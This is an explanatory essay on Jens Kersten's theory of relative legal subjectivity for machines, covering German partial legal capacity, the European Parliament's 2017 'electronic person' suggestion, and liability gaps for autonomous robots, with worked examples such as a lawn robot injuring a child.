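# Jens Kersten on electronic personhood and graded legal status for machines

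## Legal persons in German law and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status that would give a machine its own rights and duties, above all the duty to pay for damage it causes. The proposal depends on whether a machine can be a legal subject, meaning anyone or anything that has rights and duties in law. Jens Kersten, who holds the chair of public law and administrative science at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, argues in two articles that the law can make a machine a legal subject. The first appeared in 2015 in *JuristenZeitung*, a general German law journal (pages 1 to 8). The second, "Relative Rechtssubjektivität" ("relative legal subjectivity"), is about autonomous automata and emergent swarms and appeared in 2017 in the *Zeitschrift für Rechtssoziologie*.

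In *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, a 2018 book review, Kersten asked whether machines should face people as objects or as juristic persons. A juristic person is a legal subject that is not a human being, such as a company or an association. Jurists argued about what such persons are long before the debate about robots began, and much of that debate reuses their arguments.

### Legal capacity in the Civil Code

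Section 1 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), in force since 1900, provides in a single sentence that the legal capacity of a human being begins with the completion of birth. It does not define legal capacity. *Rechtstheoretische Konzeptionen von Rechtssubjektivität im Hinblick auf künstlich intelligente Systeme* (Hagedorn 2024), a Vienna dissertation proposal, reports that commentators define it, with hardly any dispute, as the ability to bear rights or duties. The word "ability" is unfortunate because a person doesn't have to be able to do anything to have legal capacity. A newborn too ill to survive has it, and so does an adult in a coma. For this reason, there was an attempt during the drafting of the Code to write "legal personality" instead.

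Being human was not always enough to have legal capacity. Roman slaves could conclude contracts for their owners but could neither bind themselves nor acquire rights. In 1935 the jurist Karl Larenz proposed rewriting section 1 of the German Civil Code so that only people "of German blood" would stand within the law. Hagedorn recalls this as a warning to anyone who wants to redesign legal capacity, because a status that depends on belonging to a group can also exclude people. The warning is fair, but it applies more to taking legal capacity away from humans than to granting it to machines.

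Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, explains that a legal subject can make declarations that have legal effect, be a party to a contract or another legal relationship, and sue and be sued. A legal object, such as a car being sold, can only be what such a relationship is about. Hawighorst has no doubt that AI systems are objects at present.

Companies have legal capacity, which is hard to explain if that capacity belongs to humans by nature. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of the early nineteenth century, wrote in 1840 that every individual human, and only the individual human, has legal capacity. But he allowed that the law could transfer this capacity to something else and so create an artificial juristic person. This is very useful in practice because a company can then own a factory and owe a bank loan in its own name. A creditor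 has one debtor to sue, and the company still owes the debt after a shareholder sells their shares.

Whether the company analogy supports legal personhood for robots depends on why companies qualify. The Federal Constitutional Court has looked to the "personal substrate" of a juristic person, meaning the human beings behind it. The jurist Jan-Erik Schirmer, whom Hagedorn quotes, observes that courts are very reluctant to create a legal subject that cannot be traced back to an individual human, as embryos and associations can. A robot has no members, but neither does a foundation, which German law accepts as a juristic person although it is a pool of assets tied to a purpose. A foundation does have a human founder who sets its purpose and a human board that pursues it, but one could say something similar about a robot's maker and operator. The company analogy therefore neither establishes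 legal personhood for machines nor rules it out.

When German courts accepted that a civil-law partnership (the simplest form of business association) has legal capacity, they also applied the liability rules for commercial partnerships to it by analogy, which make the partners liable for the firm's debts. Hagedorn suggests that legal capacity and liability may belong together in this way, and adds that someone would still have to work out how an AI system would pay.

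The Code distinguishes legal capacity from the capacity to make contracts (*Geschäftsfähigkeit*) and responsibility for fault (*Verschuldensfähigkeit*). A three-year-old who inherits a house has legal capacity and therefore owns it, with the duties that come with ownership. The child cannot sell the house, because the Code denies children under seven the capacity to contract, so a parent or guardian has to act. If the child sets fire to a neighbour's shed, the Code does not hold a child of that age responsible for the damage. Unlike legal capacity, both rules depend on what a particular person can understand and decide.

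Forster and Rieder (2021) argue in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that the BGB rules out the seemingly simple solution of letting robots conclude valid contracts without settling their legal status. Capacity to contract presupposes legal capacity, so someone who cannot hold rights and duties cannot validly enter into transactions. Roman law could separate the two, as it did with slaves, but doing so in the BGB would break the code's system.

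A legislature could make a robot a legal subject without deciding whether the robot can conclude a contract or be at fault for an accident. Hagedorn even suggests that no responsibility can follow from legal capacity alone, because the law ties responsibility to individual abilities. Further rules would be needed, or a form of liability that does not require fault.

### Partial legal capacity

Partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) lies between the status of a full legal subject and that of a mere object. It is legal capacity limited to certain rights and duties. The standard example is the unborn child, which has no legal capacity by the wording of section 1 of the Civil Code, because legal capacity begins when birth is complete. Yet section 1923 treats a child already conceived when someone dies as if it had been born before the death, so that it can inherit if it is later born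 alive. Section 844 lets a child claim lost maintenance from someone who killed the person who would have had to support it, even if the child was conceived but not yet born at the time of the injury. Some jurists prefer to call this a fiction in the child's favour, but either way the unborn child has a few definite rights and no general legal status.

Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (2014) treats cases like this as normal. Gruber holds that legal capacity developed gradually, through intermediate stages, and that new kinds of partial subject can appear whenever a new social or technical problem arises in law.

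Schirmer points out on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that the law presumes a full legal person's abstract legal capacity extends to specific rights. If a robot had that status, opponents of each further right would have to explain why the robot should not have it. Schirmer calls this the "humanization trap". With partial capacity, by contrast, a robot starts with no rights or duties, and whoever wants to add one has to justify it.

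Forster and Rieder point out that full equality with humans would raise questions such as whether a robot may marry or inherit, and whether it needs protection from physical pain when it has no biological body. They consider full equality unnecessary and at odds with the human-centred orientation of the German constitution. They favour giving robots only the rights and duties that make dealings with them easier.

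All of these writers treat partial legal capacity as a special arrangement alongside ordinary, full capacity. Kersten is more radical because he treats every legal status, including that of humans, as a sum of rights and duties.

### What Parliament asked for in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations on civil law rules for robots, numbered P8_TA(2017)0051. Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution also covers medical robots, jobs and a possible European robotics agency, so the margin does not measure support for electronic persons. The vote did not make law. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union it can ask the European Commission to do so. The Commission may decline, giving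 its reasons.

The electronic person appears in paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). In the opening words of paragraph 59 Parliament calls on the Commission, when it assesses the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Six examples follow:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as with cars;
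- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than step in where insurance is missing;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a decision between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single contribution and regular ones;
- (e) an individual number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with a robot can look up its fund;
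- (f) "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run".

Under point (f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could have the "status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The point also suggests, more vaguely, that electronic personality might apply where robots decide autonomously or deal with third parties on their own.

Parliament sets no threshold for how sophisticated a robot must be. Paragraph 1 lists features for a common definition of a smart robot: it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapts its behaviour to them, has at least a minor physical form and is not biologically alive. The ability to learn is optional. The recitals, which give the reasons for the resolution, describe a robot's autonomy as purely technological, so consciousness and feeling play no part. The physical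 requirement would exclude a trading program with no body, even though Forster and Rieder use high-frequency trading, in which an algorithm decides when and how much to buy, to show that machines pose problems for contract law.

As worded, the status consists of one duty, to make good damage, and Parliament lists no rights to go with it. It also does not say in point (f) where a robot would get the money to pay, although a registered fund of the kind in point (e) is an obvious candidate. In German legal terms, this status is much closer to partial than to full legal capacity. Forster and Rieder likewise develop it as a third category of legal subject, beside natural and juristic persons, in which robots have legal capacity only as far as is sensible and necessary.

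The resolution has a different reputation. Forster and Rieder themselves write in their introduction that Parliament called on the Commission to give autonomous robots the status of an e-person in a new directive. The press had already given a similar impression. The Independent published *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* after the Legal Affairs Committee had passed the draft by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, but before the full Parliament voted. Someone who read only that headline would expect the plenary vote to make robots persons, or at least to demand it.

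The official text does not support this. Parliament asked the Commission to consider the status "in the long run", as the last of six examples on an open list. Its requests are firmer in paragraph 65, where it asks for a proposal for a directive that follows the recommendations in the annex. The annex's section on civil liability says that a compulsory insurance scheme "should be established" and supplemented by a fund, but does not mention electronic persons. The preamble to the annexed code of conduct for robotics engineers states that such a code should regard humans, not robots, as the responsible agents.

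In paragraph 56, Parliament notes that, at least at the present stage, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also wants the trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. This is in tension with the recitals, where Parliament reasons that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. That reasoning points towards placing responsibility on the machine itself.

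Paragraph 59(f) still has some significance. In its recitals, Parliament asked whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one, and asserted that the traditional rules would not suffice once a robot can make autonomous decisions. Hawighorst credits the resolution with bringing political attention to an idea that only a few scholars had defended, and calls it a proposal. That term is roughly accurate, provided it is not taken to mean a demand.

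Those scholars had been writing on the subject long before the resolution. Hawighorst lists Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner in 2004, Gunther Teubner in 2006 and Andreas Matthias in 2010, among others. Kersten's article in *JuristenZeitung* also came out two years before the resolution. His "Relative Rechtssubjektivität" followed in September 2017, seven months after the vote, in an issue of the *Zeitschrift für Rechtssoziologie* on new theories of the legal subject, which Gruber introduced together with Sophie Arndt. According to Hagedorn, this second article draws on Hans Kelsen's legal theory, which is much older than the robot debate and in which being a person in law means only having legal duties and rights.

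## Kersten's view: legal status as a variable set of rights and duties

Kersten adopts Kelsen's idea almost word for word. In his 2017 article, as Hagedorn quotes it, the legal status of a legal subject is "nothing other than the sum of its rights and duties". Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, rejected the view that a free will or a rational nature comes first and the law then attaches rights to it. On his account, a person exists only in the world of legal norms, while a human being belongs to the physical world. Calling a woman a person in law therefore adds nothing to her rights and duties.

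### From status to function

According to Kersten, legal subjectivity used to depend on status, meaning what kind of being someone is, but the law is shifting towards an understanding based on interests. A lawyer who thinks in terms of interests asks what a particular right or duty would be good for, rather than whether a robot is the right sort of thing to have rights. Hagedorn compares this with a distinction the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher drew in 1997 between the view that humans and persons are the same group and the view that being a person depends on certain features, which some humans may lack and some non-humans may have.

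If legal status is only a sum of rights and duties, and interests decide which ones it includes, the law can give different subjects different rights and duties. Kersten calls this a "functional relativisation" of legal subjectivity. The table shows what rights and duties an adult, a limited company and a care robot that lifts patients and orders their supplies might have. The care robot's column is hypothetical, and a legislature could fill it in quite differently.

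| Right or duty | Adult human | Limited company | Care robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | Only a fund reserved for damages |
| Conclude contracts | Yes | Yes, through its directors | Only for a patient's everyday supplies |
| Pay for damage | Yes | Yes, from its own assets | Yes, up to the amount in the fund |
| Appear in court | Yes | Yes | Only as a defendant |
| Inherit | Yes | Yes, under a will | No |
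| Marry | Yes | No | No |
| Bodily integrity | Yes | No | No |

The most attractive feature of Kersten's view is that it divides the question of whether a robot is a person into smaller questions about particular rights and duties, which a legislature can answer separately. Companies are already legal persons, although they lack several of the rights humans have, and people don't find that odd.

The word "sum" is imprecise, though. Someone who sells a car loses a right, but no German lawyer would say that their legal status has changed. The sum therefore has to consist of the kinds of rights and duties that a subject can hold, as in the table, whether or not the subject currently holds them. This revision is sensible, although it brings back the "ability" from the ordinary definition of legal capacity.

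Under the presumption Schirmer describes, the human's list of rights and duties is open-ended, while the care robot's contains only what a statute puts there. Hagedorn asks what purpose section 1 of the Civil Code still serves if legal subjectivity is just a bundle of other norms. One answer is that section 1 gives every human the open-ended list at birth.

### Kelsen's definition of law

Hagedorn notes that Kelsen defined law as the regulation of human behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a legal order that puts duties on machines. Apart from this, Hagedorn thinks Kelsen's theory would probably allow non-human legal subjects.

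This is a real difficulty, but Kelsen faced a similar one with companies. He treated a company's duties as human beings' duties that lawyers ascribe to the company. When a company owes rent, one norm requires the managing director to pay it out of the company's account, and others govern what a court and a bailiff do if the director doesn't, so every norm involved regulates what a human does.

A robot's duty to pay damages can be restated in the same way. An administrator must pay the victim from the robot's fund, and a court can order the payment. "The robot owes 10,000 euros" is then shorthand for what several people must do with that fund.

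A duty to drive carefully is much harder to translate into human duties if no human is driving. A statute could declare that the car has this duty, but for Kelsen a legal duty exists only where a sanction follows the opposite behaviour, and the sanction would again fall on money that a human has paid in. Kelsen's theory therefore supports Kersten fairly well on property and payment, but much less well on the idea that a machine could itself obey or break the law.

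Kelsen's theory also gives no reason to choose machines, since a legislature could use it to make a river or a statue a legal subject. That reason has to come from Kersten's appeal to interests. A care robot has no obvious interest of its own in having a bank account, but the patient's supplier has an interest in a valid contract, and a visitor whom the robot injures has an interest in compensation. Unless machines turn out to have interests themselves, their rights and duties exist for the people who deal with them, which makes Kersten's position less radical than the phrase "legal subjectivity for machines" suggests.

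### Tools, implants and autonomous machines

Many machines do not raise the question of legal status. Kersten's 2015 article distinguishes instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous relations between humans and machines. Existing German law gives some idea of why each needs its own treatment.

In an instrumental relation, the machine carries out a human's decisions. A surgeon who steers a robotic arm from a console is operating on the patient, and the arm is an object like a scalpel. The surgeon or the hospital is liable if the surgeon cuts in the wrong place, and the manufacturer is liable if the arm is defective, so a separate legal status for the arm would add nothing.

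An implant is an example of a symbiotic relation. A pacemaker in a warehouse is property that can be sold. Under the prevailing view in German law, it becomes part of the body once it is implanted. Anyone who deliberately damages it is then injuring a person, and a supplier who has not been paid cannot demand it back. The law thus protects the implant by extending the patient's protection to it. Giving the implant its own rights would be a bad idea, because someone could assert them against the patient. Cases are harder when the manufacturer can change an implant's settings remotely, because a company then partly controls something inside the patient's body. The patient's rights are still the ones that need strengthening in such cases.

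Only the autonomous relation calls for anything like relative legal subjectivity. Here the machine makes decisions that no human has fixed in advance, so it is hard to treat as a tool, and doing so may leave a liability gap.

The borders between these relations are blurred, as Kersten's later work shows. The 2018 review discusses a chapter by the media scholar Dawid Kasprowicz on robots that work alongside people. The worker no longer directs the machine from a central console, and the shift between leading and being led is gradual. The same robot could be a tool while a worker guides its arm and an autonomous machine when it later chooses the next part itself.

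This fits a theory in which legal status is relative, but it causes a practical problem. Although a court can decide after an accident which relation existed at the time, a registered legal status with its own fund cannot switch on and off during a shift. A legislature would therefore have to grant the status to a type of machine and accept that it will sometimes apply when the machine is used only as a tool.

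### Human swarms and machine swarms

Kersten's 2017 article in the Zeitschrift für Rechtssoziologie also deals with swarms. He had already described swarms of people in *Leviathan und Hive* (2012). In such a swarm, individuals act without central control or hierarchy, and their collective effect exceeds the sum of their individual actions. The main examples are flash mobs, such as beach parties on the island of Sylt with up to 5,000 people, or a girl's birthday party to which 1,600 came.

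Flash mobs form through messages that people forward to each other, so nobody knows beforehand whether ten or a thousand will turn up. Participants switch quickly between acting alone and acting in parallel, and each decides whether to join or leave. Kersten concludes that this structure lets people act together purposefully while strategically avoiding a collective subject to which anyone could attribute the action. German assembly law provides for assemblies to have a leader and give advance notice, but a flash mob has no leader and has usually dispersed before the police can apply the rules.

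Sections 961 to 964 of the Civil Code deal with swarms of bees. If a swarm flies off, its owner must pursue it without delay or lose ownership, and may enter other people's land during the pursuit. If several swarms merge, the owners who followed them become co-owners of the combined swarm. Because the law cannot control where bees fly, it regulates what happens between people afterwards. Kersten infers that any law on swarms has to take account of how the swarm works.

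Kersten distinguishes human swarms from those of animals, computers and robots. Computer models of flocking typically give each unit three rules: keep your distance, match your neighbours' direction and stay close to the group. Kersten considers these rules too schematic to describe what people do with social media. Human swarms also differ legally, because people who form one are exercising basic rights such as freedom of assembly or expression, while a group of delivery drones is not.

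The difference between flash mobs and drone swarms matters for relative legal subjectivity because there are always individual legal subjects behind a flash mob, even if the police cannot find them, while in a drone swarm perhaps neither the individual drones nor the group is a legal subject. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner accordingly treat swarms as a separate liability problem, alongside individual software agents and close combinations of humans and AI.

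A legislature could try to give the drone swarm its own set of duties, but a debtor has to be identifiable when payment is due. If twenty drones cause a crash and then split into two groups that join other fleets, it is unclear which group owes the money. Kersten's formula explains what a legal status consists of, but not what counts as the same holder over time. Companies have registers and merger rules to settle that question. For drones, the old bee rules suggest a simpler solution, which is to find the owners and divide the loss among them.

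### The objection from human dignity

Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg, holds that the law must keep its "human orientation". According to Hagedorn, those who hold this view regard protecting human beings as the law's primary purpose and see legal subjectivity as an expression of human dignity, which Article 1(1) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. On this view, extending legal subjectivity to machines would weaken a status that exists for the sake of humans.

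Kersten replies that dignity gives humans no "right to be the only legal subject". Article 1(1) guarantees that every human is a legal subject, and on Kersten's reading it does not rule out others.

This guarantee protects humans from a possible consequence of Kersten's own theory. If legal status varies with function, someone could propose shortening the list of rights and duties for humans who function badly, and Hagedorn observes that theories based on particular abilities do allow people to deny the status to some humans. Kersten can answer that the constitution sets a minimum, which is consistent with Kelsen because the minimum is itself a legal norm. But legal subjectivity is then not equally relative for everyone. A legislature can abolish the care robot's status, while the Basic Law prohibits even constitutional amendments that affect the principle in Article 1.

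Kersten successfully answers the claim that the constitution forbids making machines legal subjects. Companies have long been legal subjects, and this has not reduced any human's legal status. The modern legal concept of dignity also supports his reply, because it does not depend on intelligence. Kant based dignity on moral autonomy, which a very capable machine might one day seem to possess. Hagedorn points out that the law now protects every human regardless of reason or autonomy, so its concept of dignity is only partly Kantian. A legislature can therefore give even a very intelligent machine legal capacity without implying that it has dignity.

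Hilgendorf's demand can also be a claim about policy, and the reply is weaker against that claim. A legal status may leave everyone's dignity intact and still work against people. If a hospital puts its care robots into separate legal persons with small funds, and an injured patient can then claim only from the fund, the patient remains a full legal subject but is worse off than before. Giving machines rights brings a further risk, because judges would have to weigh those rights against the rights of humans. A status that consists only of duties avoids this second problem but not the first. Whether a status works against people therefore depends on which rights and duties it includes, and a defender of Kersten could fairly say that this is his point.

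Kersten also shares more with Hilgendorf than the dispute suggests. In the 2018 review, Kersten welcomes a proposal to combine a Kantian idea of autonomy with the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who treats things as participants in social action. Kersten thinks the Kantian idea provides an ethical and legal orientation that Latour's "parliament of things" lacks. He still wants lawyers to assess new technology with an open image of the human being, because people's relation to technology keeps changing.

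### Would an electronic person have basic rights?

Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic juristic persons, as far as the nature of each right allows. A newspaper company can invoke freedom of the press, for example, but has no right to bodily integrity. If electronic persons counted as juristic persons under this article, they might gain constitutional rights even if their status was meant only for liability.

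Limited capacity alone would not prevent this. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied the article to partnerships that civil law does not class as juristic persons. The greater obstacle is that the court looks to the humans behind an organisation. A company's property deserves protection because people pursue their own aims through the company. The humans behind a care robot are its owner and operator, who already have basic rights of their own. If the state seized the robot's fund, the hospital that paid into it could complain, so the robot would not need to.

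Procedural rights are different, because the court lets even public bodies, which generally cannot rely on basic rights, invoke the right to a hearing and the right to the judge assigned by law. An electronic person that can be sued would probably need the same rights, if only because a judgment against a party that had no hearing is unfair to whoever pays. Partial capacity would thus bring few basic rights automatically, though a careful legislature would write the limits into the statute.

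### When an interface has to stay visible

Kersten's concern for human freedom is clearest in the 2018 review, which touches on legal status only briefly. The book under review is about technology that blends into everyday life so well that people no longer consciously operate it. One example is a "smart floor" that tracks an elderly resident's movements at home and reacts when something goes wrong. Residents give up some independence so that they can keep living in their own homes. The whole floor is an interface, hidden because they prefer not to notice it.

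Kersten describes this as a conflict within a single basic right, the general right of personality, which protects a person's freedom to shape their own life. The resident's freedom is at stake on both sides, so banning the floor would be as questionable as installing it everywhere. Kersten suggests offering different forms of assisted living between which residents can consciously choose, in which case the floor may be out of sight as long as residents remain aware of the choice.

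At work, the same right must ensure that smooth cooperation with a robot does not exhaust employees mentally or physically. For self-driving cars, Kersten wants criteria for where an interface may disappear and where it must reappear to protect the user's autonomy and responsibility. Such criteria would also help to divide responsibility among developers, manufacturers, owners, users, lawmakers and road authorities. Kersten does not give a finished test, but the examples suggest a rough rule that people need a visible interface where they must make a decision or answer for the result. For example, a passenger who is supposed to take over in an emergency has to know that the car is handing over control.

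Kersten asks whether machines should be objects or juristic persons, and whether they should look plainly mechanical or have a human or animal shape that invites trust. The review leaves both questions open but warns that people who give machines a friendly shape or voice end up deceiving themselves about what the machines are, and legal personhood could easily add to the deception. For example, a patient who hears that a care robot is "legally responsible" may stop asking who programmed it.

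Kersten praises a related observation by the book's co-editor Michael Andreas that people use military robots for purposes they would no longer trust themselves to pursue on ethical grounds, and then discuss only how efficient the robots are. An electronic person could similarly draw attention away from a hospital or a manufacturer. But it could make them more visible if a public register showed who runs the robot, who pays into its fund and where an injured patient can send a claim.

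## What partial or full legal capacity would do about liability gaps

A register entry helps an injured patient only if somebody behind it owes compensation and can pay. A liability gap arises when an autonomous system causes damage and existing law makes nobody pay. Supporters of electronic personhood see such gaps in contract law and in tort law, which covers compensation between people who may have no contract.

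### Contracts that no human decided on

Under the BGB, a contract needs matching declarations of will, and such a declaration requires some human conduct. Suppose a hospital's purchasing program, which chooses suppliers and quantities itself, orders 40,000 syringes instead of the usual 400. Nobody at the hospital wanted or knew about this order. Forster and Rieder examine the ways of attributing the order to the hospital and find a problem with each.

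A messenger delivers someone else's declaration, like an employee who hands over a signed letter. The hospital's program worked out the order itself, so it does not fit this role. It seems closer to an agent, which makes its own declaration on a principal's behalf. But an agent binds the principal only within its authority, and it is hard to say where that authority ends when the program determines its own actions. If the program exceeded its authority, the hospital can reject the contract. Section 179 BGB then lets the supplier claim performance or damages from the agent, but the program has no assets to meet the claim.

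Some jurists compare the order to a form that the hospital signs in blank and lets someone else fill in, but others reject the comparison. Ganseforth (2021), in *Brauchen wir eine ePerson im deutschen Recht?*, lists this solution alongside the messenger and the agent.

In practice the gap is smaller than these difficulties suggest. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, reports that the prevailing view is that such declarations are attributable to whoever uses the system, although jurists disagree about why (*Ist der Roboter haftbar?*, in the magazine Forschung & Lehre, 2020). The hospital would then owe the price of 40,000 syringes. Forster and Rieder object that a very high degree of autonomy makes this attribution doubtful. The result still seems fair, because the hospital chose to order through a program and could have capped its orders.

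Rules that depend on what someone knew or intended are harder to apply. Wendehorst imagines a pricing algorithm that learns to charge more in circumstances that usually accompany an emergency. A human trader who exploited a customer's emergency would commit usury, but a company that uses the algorithm may not know about the pattern. Making the algorithm a party to the contract would not help, because a court would still have to find an intention to exploit. Wendehorst suggests that the legislature may need to write parallel rules for machines.

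Another gap arises when a company uses software to perform its contracts. A bank whose employee wrongly assesses a customer's credit is liable for the mistake, even if it selected and supervised the employee carefully. If the bank instead uses software from a recognised supplier and follows the manual, it is not liable for the same mistake, on the prevailing view. Wendehorst thinks the better arguments favour treating highly autonomous software like the employee. That would close the gap without creating a new legal person, and the customer could sue the bank rather than the program.

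### Damage without fault

Section 823(1) BGB, the main rule of German tort law, requires intent or negligence. Forster and Rieder argue that fault is hard to establish for someone who uses an autonomous robot, because the user cannot influence or control what it does.

Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, the manufacturer is liable without fault for defective products, but jurists disagree about whether a robot that consists only of software counts as a product. When several programs work together, the victim may also be unable to prove which one caused the damage.

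Like a robot, a dog acts on its own, and section 833 BGB makes the keeper of a pet dog liable without fault when it bites. One could apply this rule to robots by analogy, but German courts have long refused to extend strict liability in this way because they regard it as an exception that only the legislature can widen.

The remaining gap concerns accidents in which the user did everything right and the victim cannot show a defect. Self-driving cars are not affected, because the Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper liable without fault for damage from its operation, whoever or whatever is driving. Wendehorst observes that the real dispute about these cars is whether keepers should go on paying the insurance premiums when manufacturers will probably cause most accidents.

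### Four designs for a robot's legal status

The smallest change Forster and Rieder consider is to give robots only the capacity to make contracts. The order for syringes would then be a valid declaration without relying on the rules for messengers and agents. But the BGB presupposes legal capacity here, and without it the program could not owe the price. The change also would not help someone injured by a robot.

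Full legal capacity would allow a robot to be held liable in contract and in tort, but the robot would still have no money to pay what it owed. Full capacity would also raise the questions about marriage and inheritance that lead Forster and Rieder to reject it.

Setting up a company around the robot, an "e-GmbH" named after the German limited liability company, would avoid the argument about whether a machine can be a person. The company would have a liability fund and pay for any damage its robot causes. Forster and Rieder call this an artificial detour that adds problems of company law. They credit the idea to Wendehorst, who is much less keen on it than this suggests. Wendehorst argues that a liable machine would need its own assets, and that a new type of company would then be a more natural choice than an electronic person. But Wendehorst thinks strict liability and compulsory insurance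 would achieve the desired results more easily than an electronic person.

Forster and Rieder prefer a special status with partial legal capacity. This status would make the robot liable for damage where no human is liable, and the legislature could add the capacity to make contracts.

Their objection to the company is weak, because a special status needs many of the same rules. Kleiner (2021), in *Die elektronische Person*, proposes a new kind of juristic person for autonomous systems and has to provide for its registration, human representative, taxes and winding-up. Company law already covers most of these matters. The special status does have the advantage that it can grant far fewer rights. An ordinary GmbH can buy land and inherit, which a robotic lawnmower does not need to do.

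The special status fits Kersten's theory best, since it is a set of rights and duties chosen for a purpose. A company's status fits too, for the same reason. Forster and Rieder cite Kersten's 2015 article on constitutional law, for example to show that the Basic Law allows exceptions to its focus on humans for social, legal or economic reasons. They do not cite Kersten for any scheme of liability. Kersten's approach requires choosing the design according to the interests involved, and the injured person's interest in compensation is an obvious place to start.

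### A lawn robot and a child's foot

Wendehorst's example is a robot lawnmower that runs over a child's foot. Suppose the damage comes to 250,000 euros and the robot has 100,000 euros of insurance and no other money.

If the owner let the robot run while children were playing on the grass, the owner was negligent and owes the full amount. Wendehorst expects liability in most cases, because nobody may use a dangerous machine with unpredictable behaviour near children's feet. The robot's unpredictability is therefore a reason to hold the owner liable, not an excuse. If the owner fenced off the lawn and followed the manual, but the robot still got through and injured a neighbour's child, fault liability probably gives the child nothing.

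The manufacturer owes 250,000 euros if the robot was defective, that is, if it lacked the safety people may expect. A mower that keeps cutting when it meets a foot is very probably defective. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have detected the defect given the state of science and technology at the relevant time. Its own failure to foresee the defect is not enough. Wagner's opinion for the German Bundestag, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner* (2026), reports no known case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence.

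Strict operator liability would spare the child both arguments. The child would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. German law has such a rule for cars but not for lawn robots.

Legal capacity alone makes nobody liable, so the legislature would also need a rule requiring the robot to compensate the child. If section 823 applied to the robot, a court would have to decide whether the lawnmower had been negligent. The table therefore assumes that the robot is strictly liable. It also assumes that the owner and the manufacturer can pay what they owe.

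| Who is liable | What the child must show | Child recovers if this succeeds | Child recovers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, for fault | Negligence | €250,000 | Nothing |
| Manufacturer, for a defective product | A defect | €250,000 | Nothing |
| Operator, strictly | That the robot caused the injury | €250,000 | Nothing |
| Robot alone, strictly | That the robot caused the injury | €100,000 | Nothing |
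| Robot strictly, alongside owner and manufacturer | That the robot caused the injury, plus negligence or a defect for the rest | €250,000 | €100,000 if only negligence and defect fail |

If an electronic person is liable alongside the humans, the child gets 100,000 euros instead of nothing when the owner was careful and the robot had no provable defect. If it replaces them as the liable party, the child gets 150,000 euros less whenever one of them would have been liable.

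With these figures, replacement would be better for children on average only if they would get nothing under existing law in more than 60 percent of such accidents. If Wendehorst is right that someone is usually liable, replacement would leave them worse off. Getting paid sooner and without a lawsuit would be worth something, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

Strict liability of the operator looks best in the table partly on the assumption that the operator can pay. If the operator had no savings and was insured for only 100,000 euros, the child would receive 100,000 euros, the same amount as from the robot. But the child would still have a claim for the remaining 150,000 euros against the operator, who may earn money later.

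### Whose money the robot would pay with

People held things legally liable long before robots existed. Forster and Rieder recount that landowners in ancient Ionia successfully sued a river for flooding their land. The fine came out of ferry fares, so passengers probably bore the cost.

Ganseforth likewise objects to electronic persons because a robot has no assets, so an insurer, a fund or the owner pays, and the operator may escape liability. Punishing the robot by destroying or reprogramming it would hurt the operator, not the robot. Ganseforth concludes that traditional legal instruments can deal with the existing problems.

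Under Roman law, an owner whose slave caused damage could either pay compensation or hand over the slave, which limited the owner's losses. The same rule for robots would let the lawnmower's owner settle a claim for 250,000 euros by handing over the used lawnmower. No one proposes this, but an electronic person with a small fund would similarly cap the owner's losses.

The usual reply is that the law can require the money in advance, through the compulsory insurance or the fund that Parliament listed in 2017. Kleiner discusses other sources, including a deposit when the robot is registered, a guarantee from a human, and a reserve that grows with the robot's earnings. Kleiner also considers a duty to top up the fund, without which a robot that injures two children in one summer might have nothing left to compensate the second.

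This reply answers the claim that a robot could never pay, but it does not show that the robot has to be a person. Liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is liable, so a policy is useless to the child if neither the owner nor the manufacturer is. An electronic person would solve that problem by being the liable party, but so would strict liability for the operator or a fund that pays victims whether or not anyone is liable. The payment of 100,000 euros in the hard case therefore supports setting money aside, which can be done without creating a new legal person.

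Forster and Rieder also report two doubts from the literature. The first is that it may be impossible to locate the AI that caused the damage, and a register does not easily solve this. A program that runs on rented servers in several countries is much harder to identify than a lawnmower with a serial number. The second is that a fund may become insolvent. Insurance reduces this risk, but the insured sum must be high enough, and 100,000 euros did not cover the harm to one foot.

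### What the EU did after 2017

The EU did not adopt electronic personhood. In November 2019, a Commission expert group concluded that autonomous systems need no legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons can be held responsible for the harm. It recommended strict liability for operators of certain risky technologies in public spaces.

Parliament moved away from its 2017 suggestion in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI which stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. It asked that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable, up to two million euros for death or injury, and be required to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault. Under these rules, the lawn robot's victim would have recovered the full 250,000 euros if the robot had counted as high-risk.

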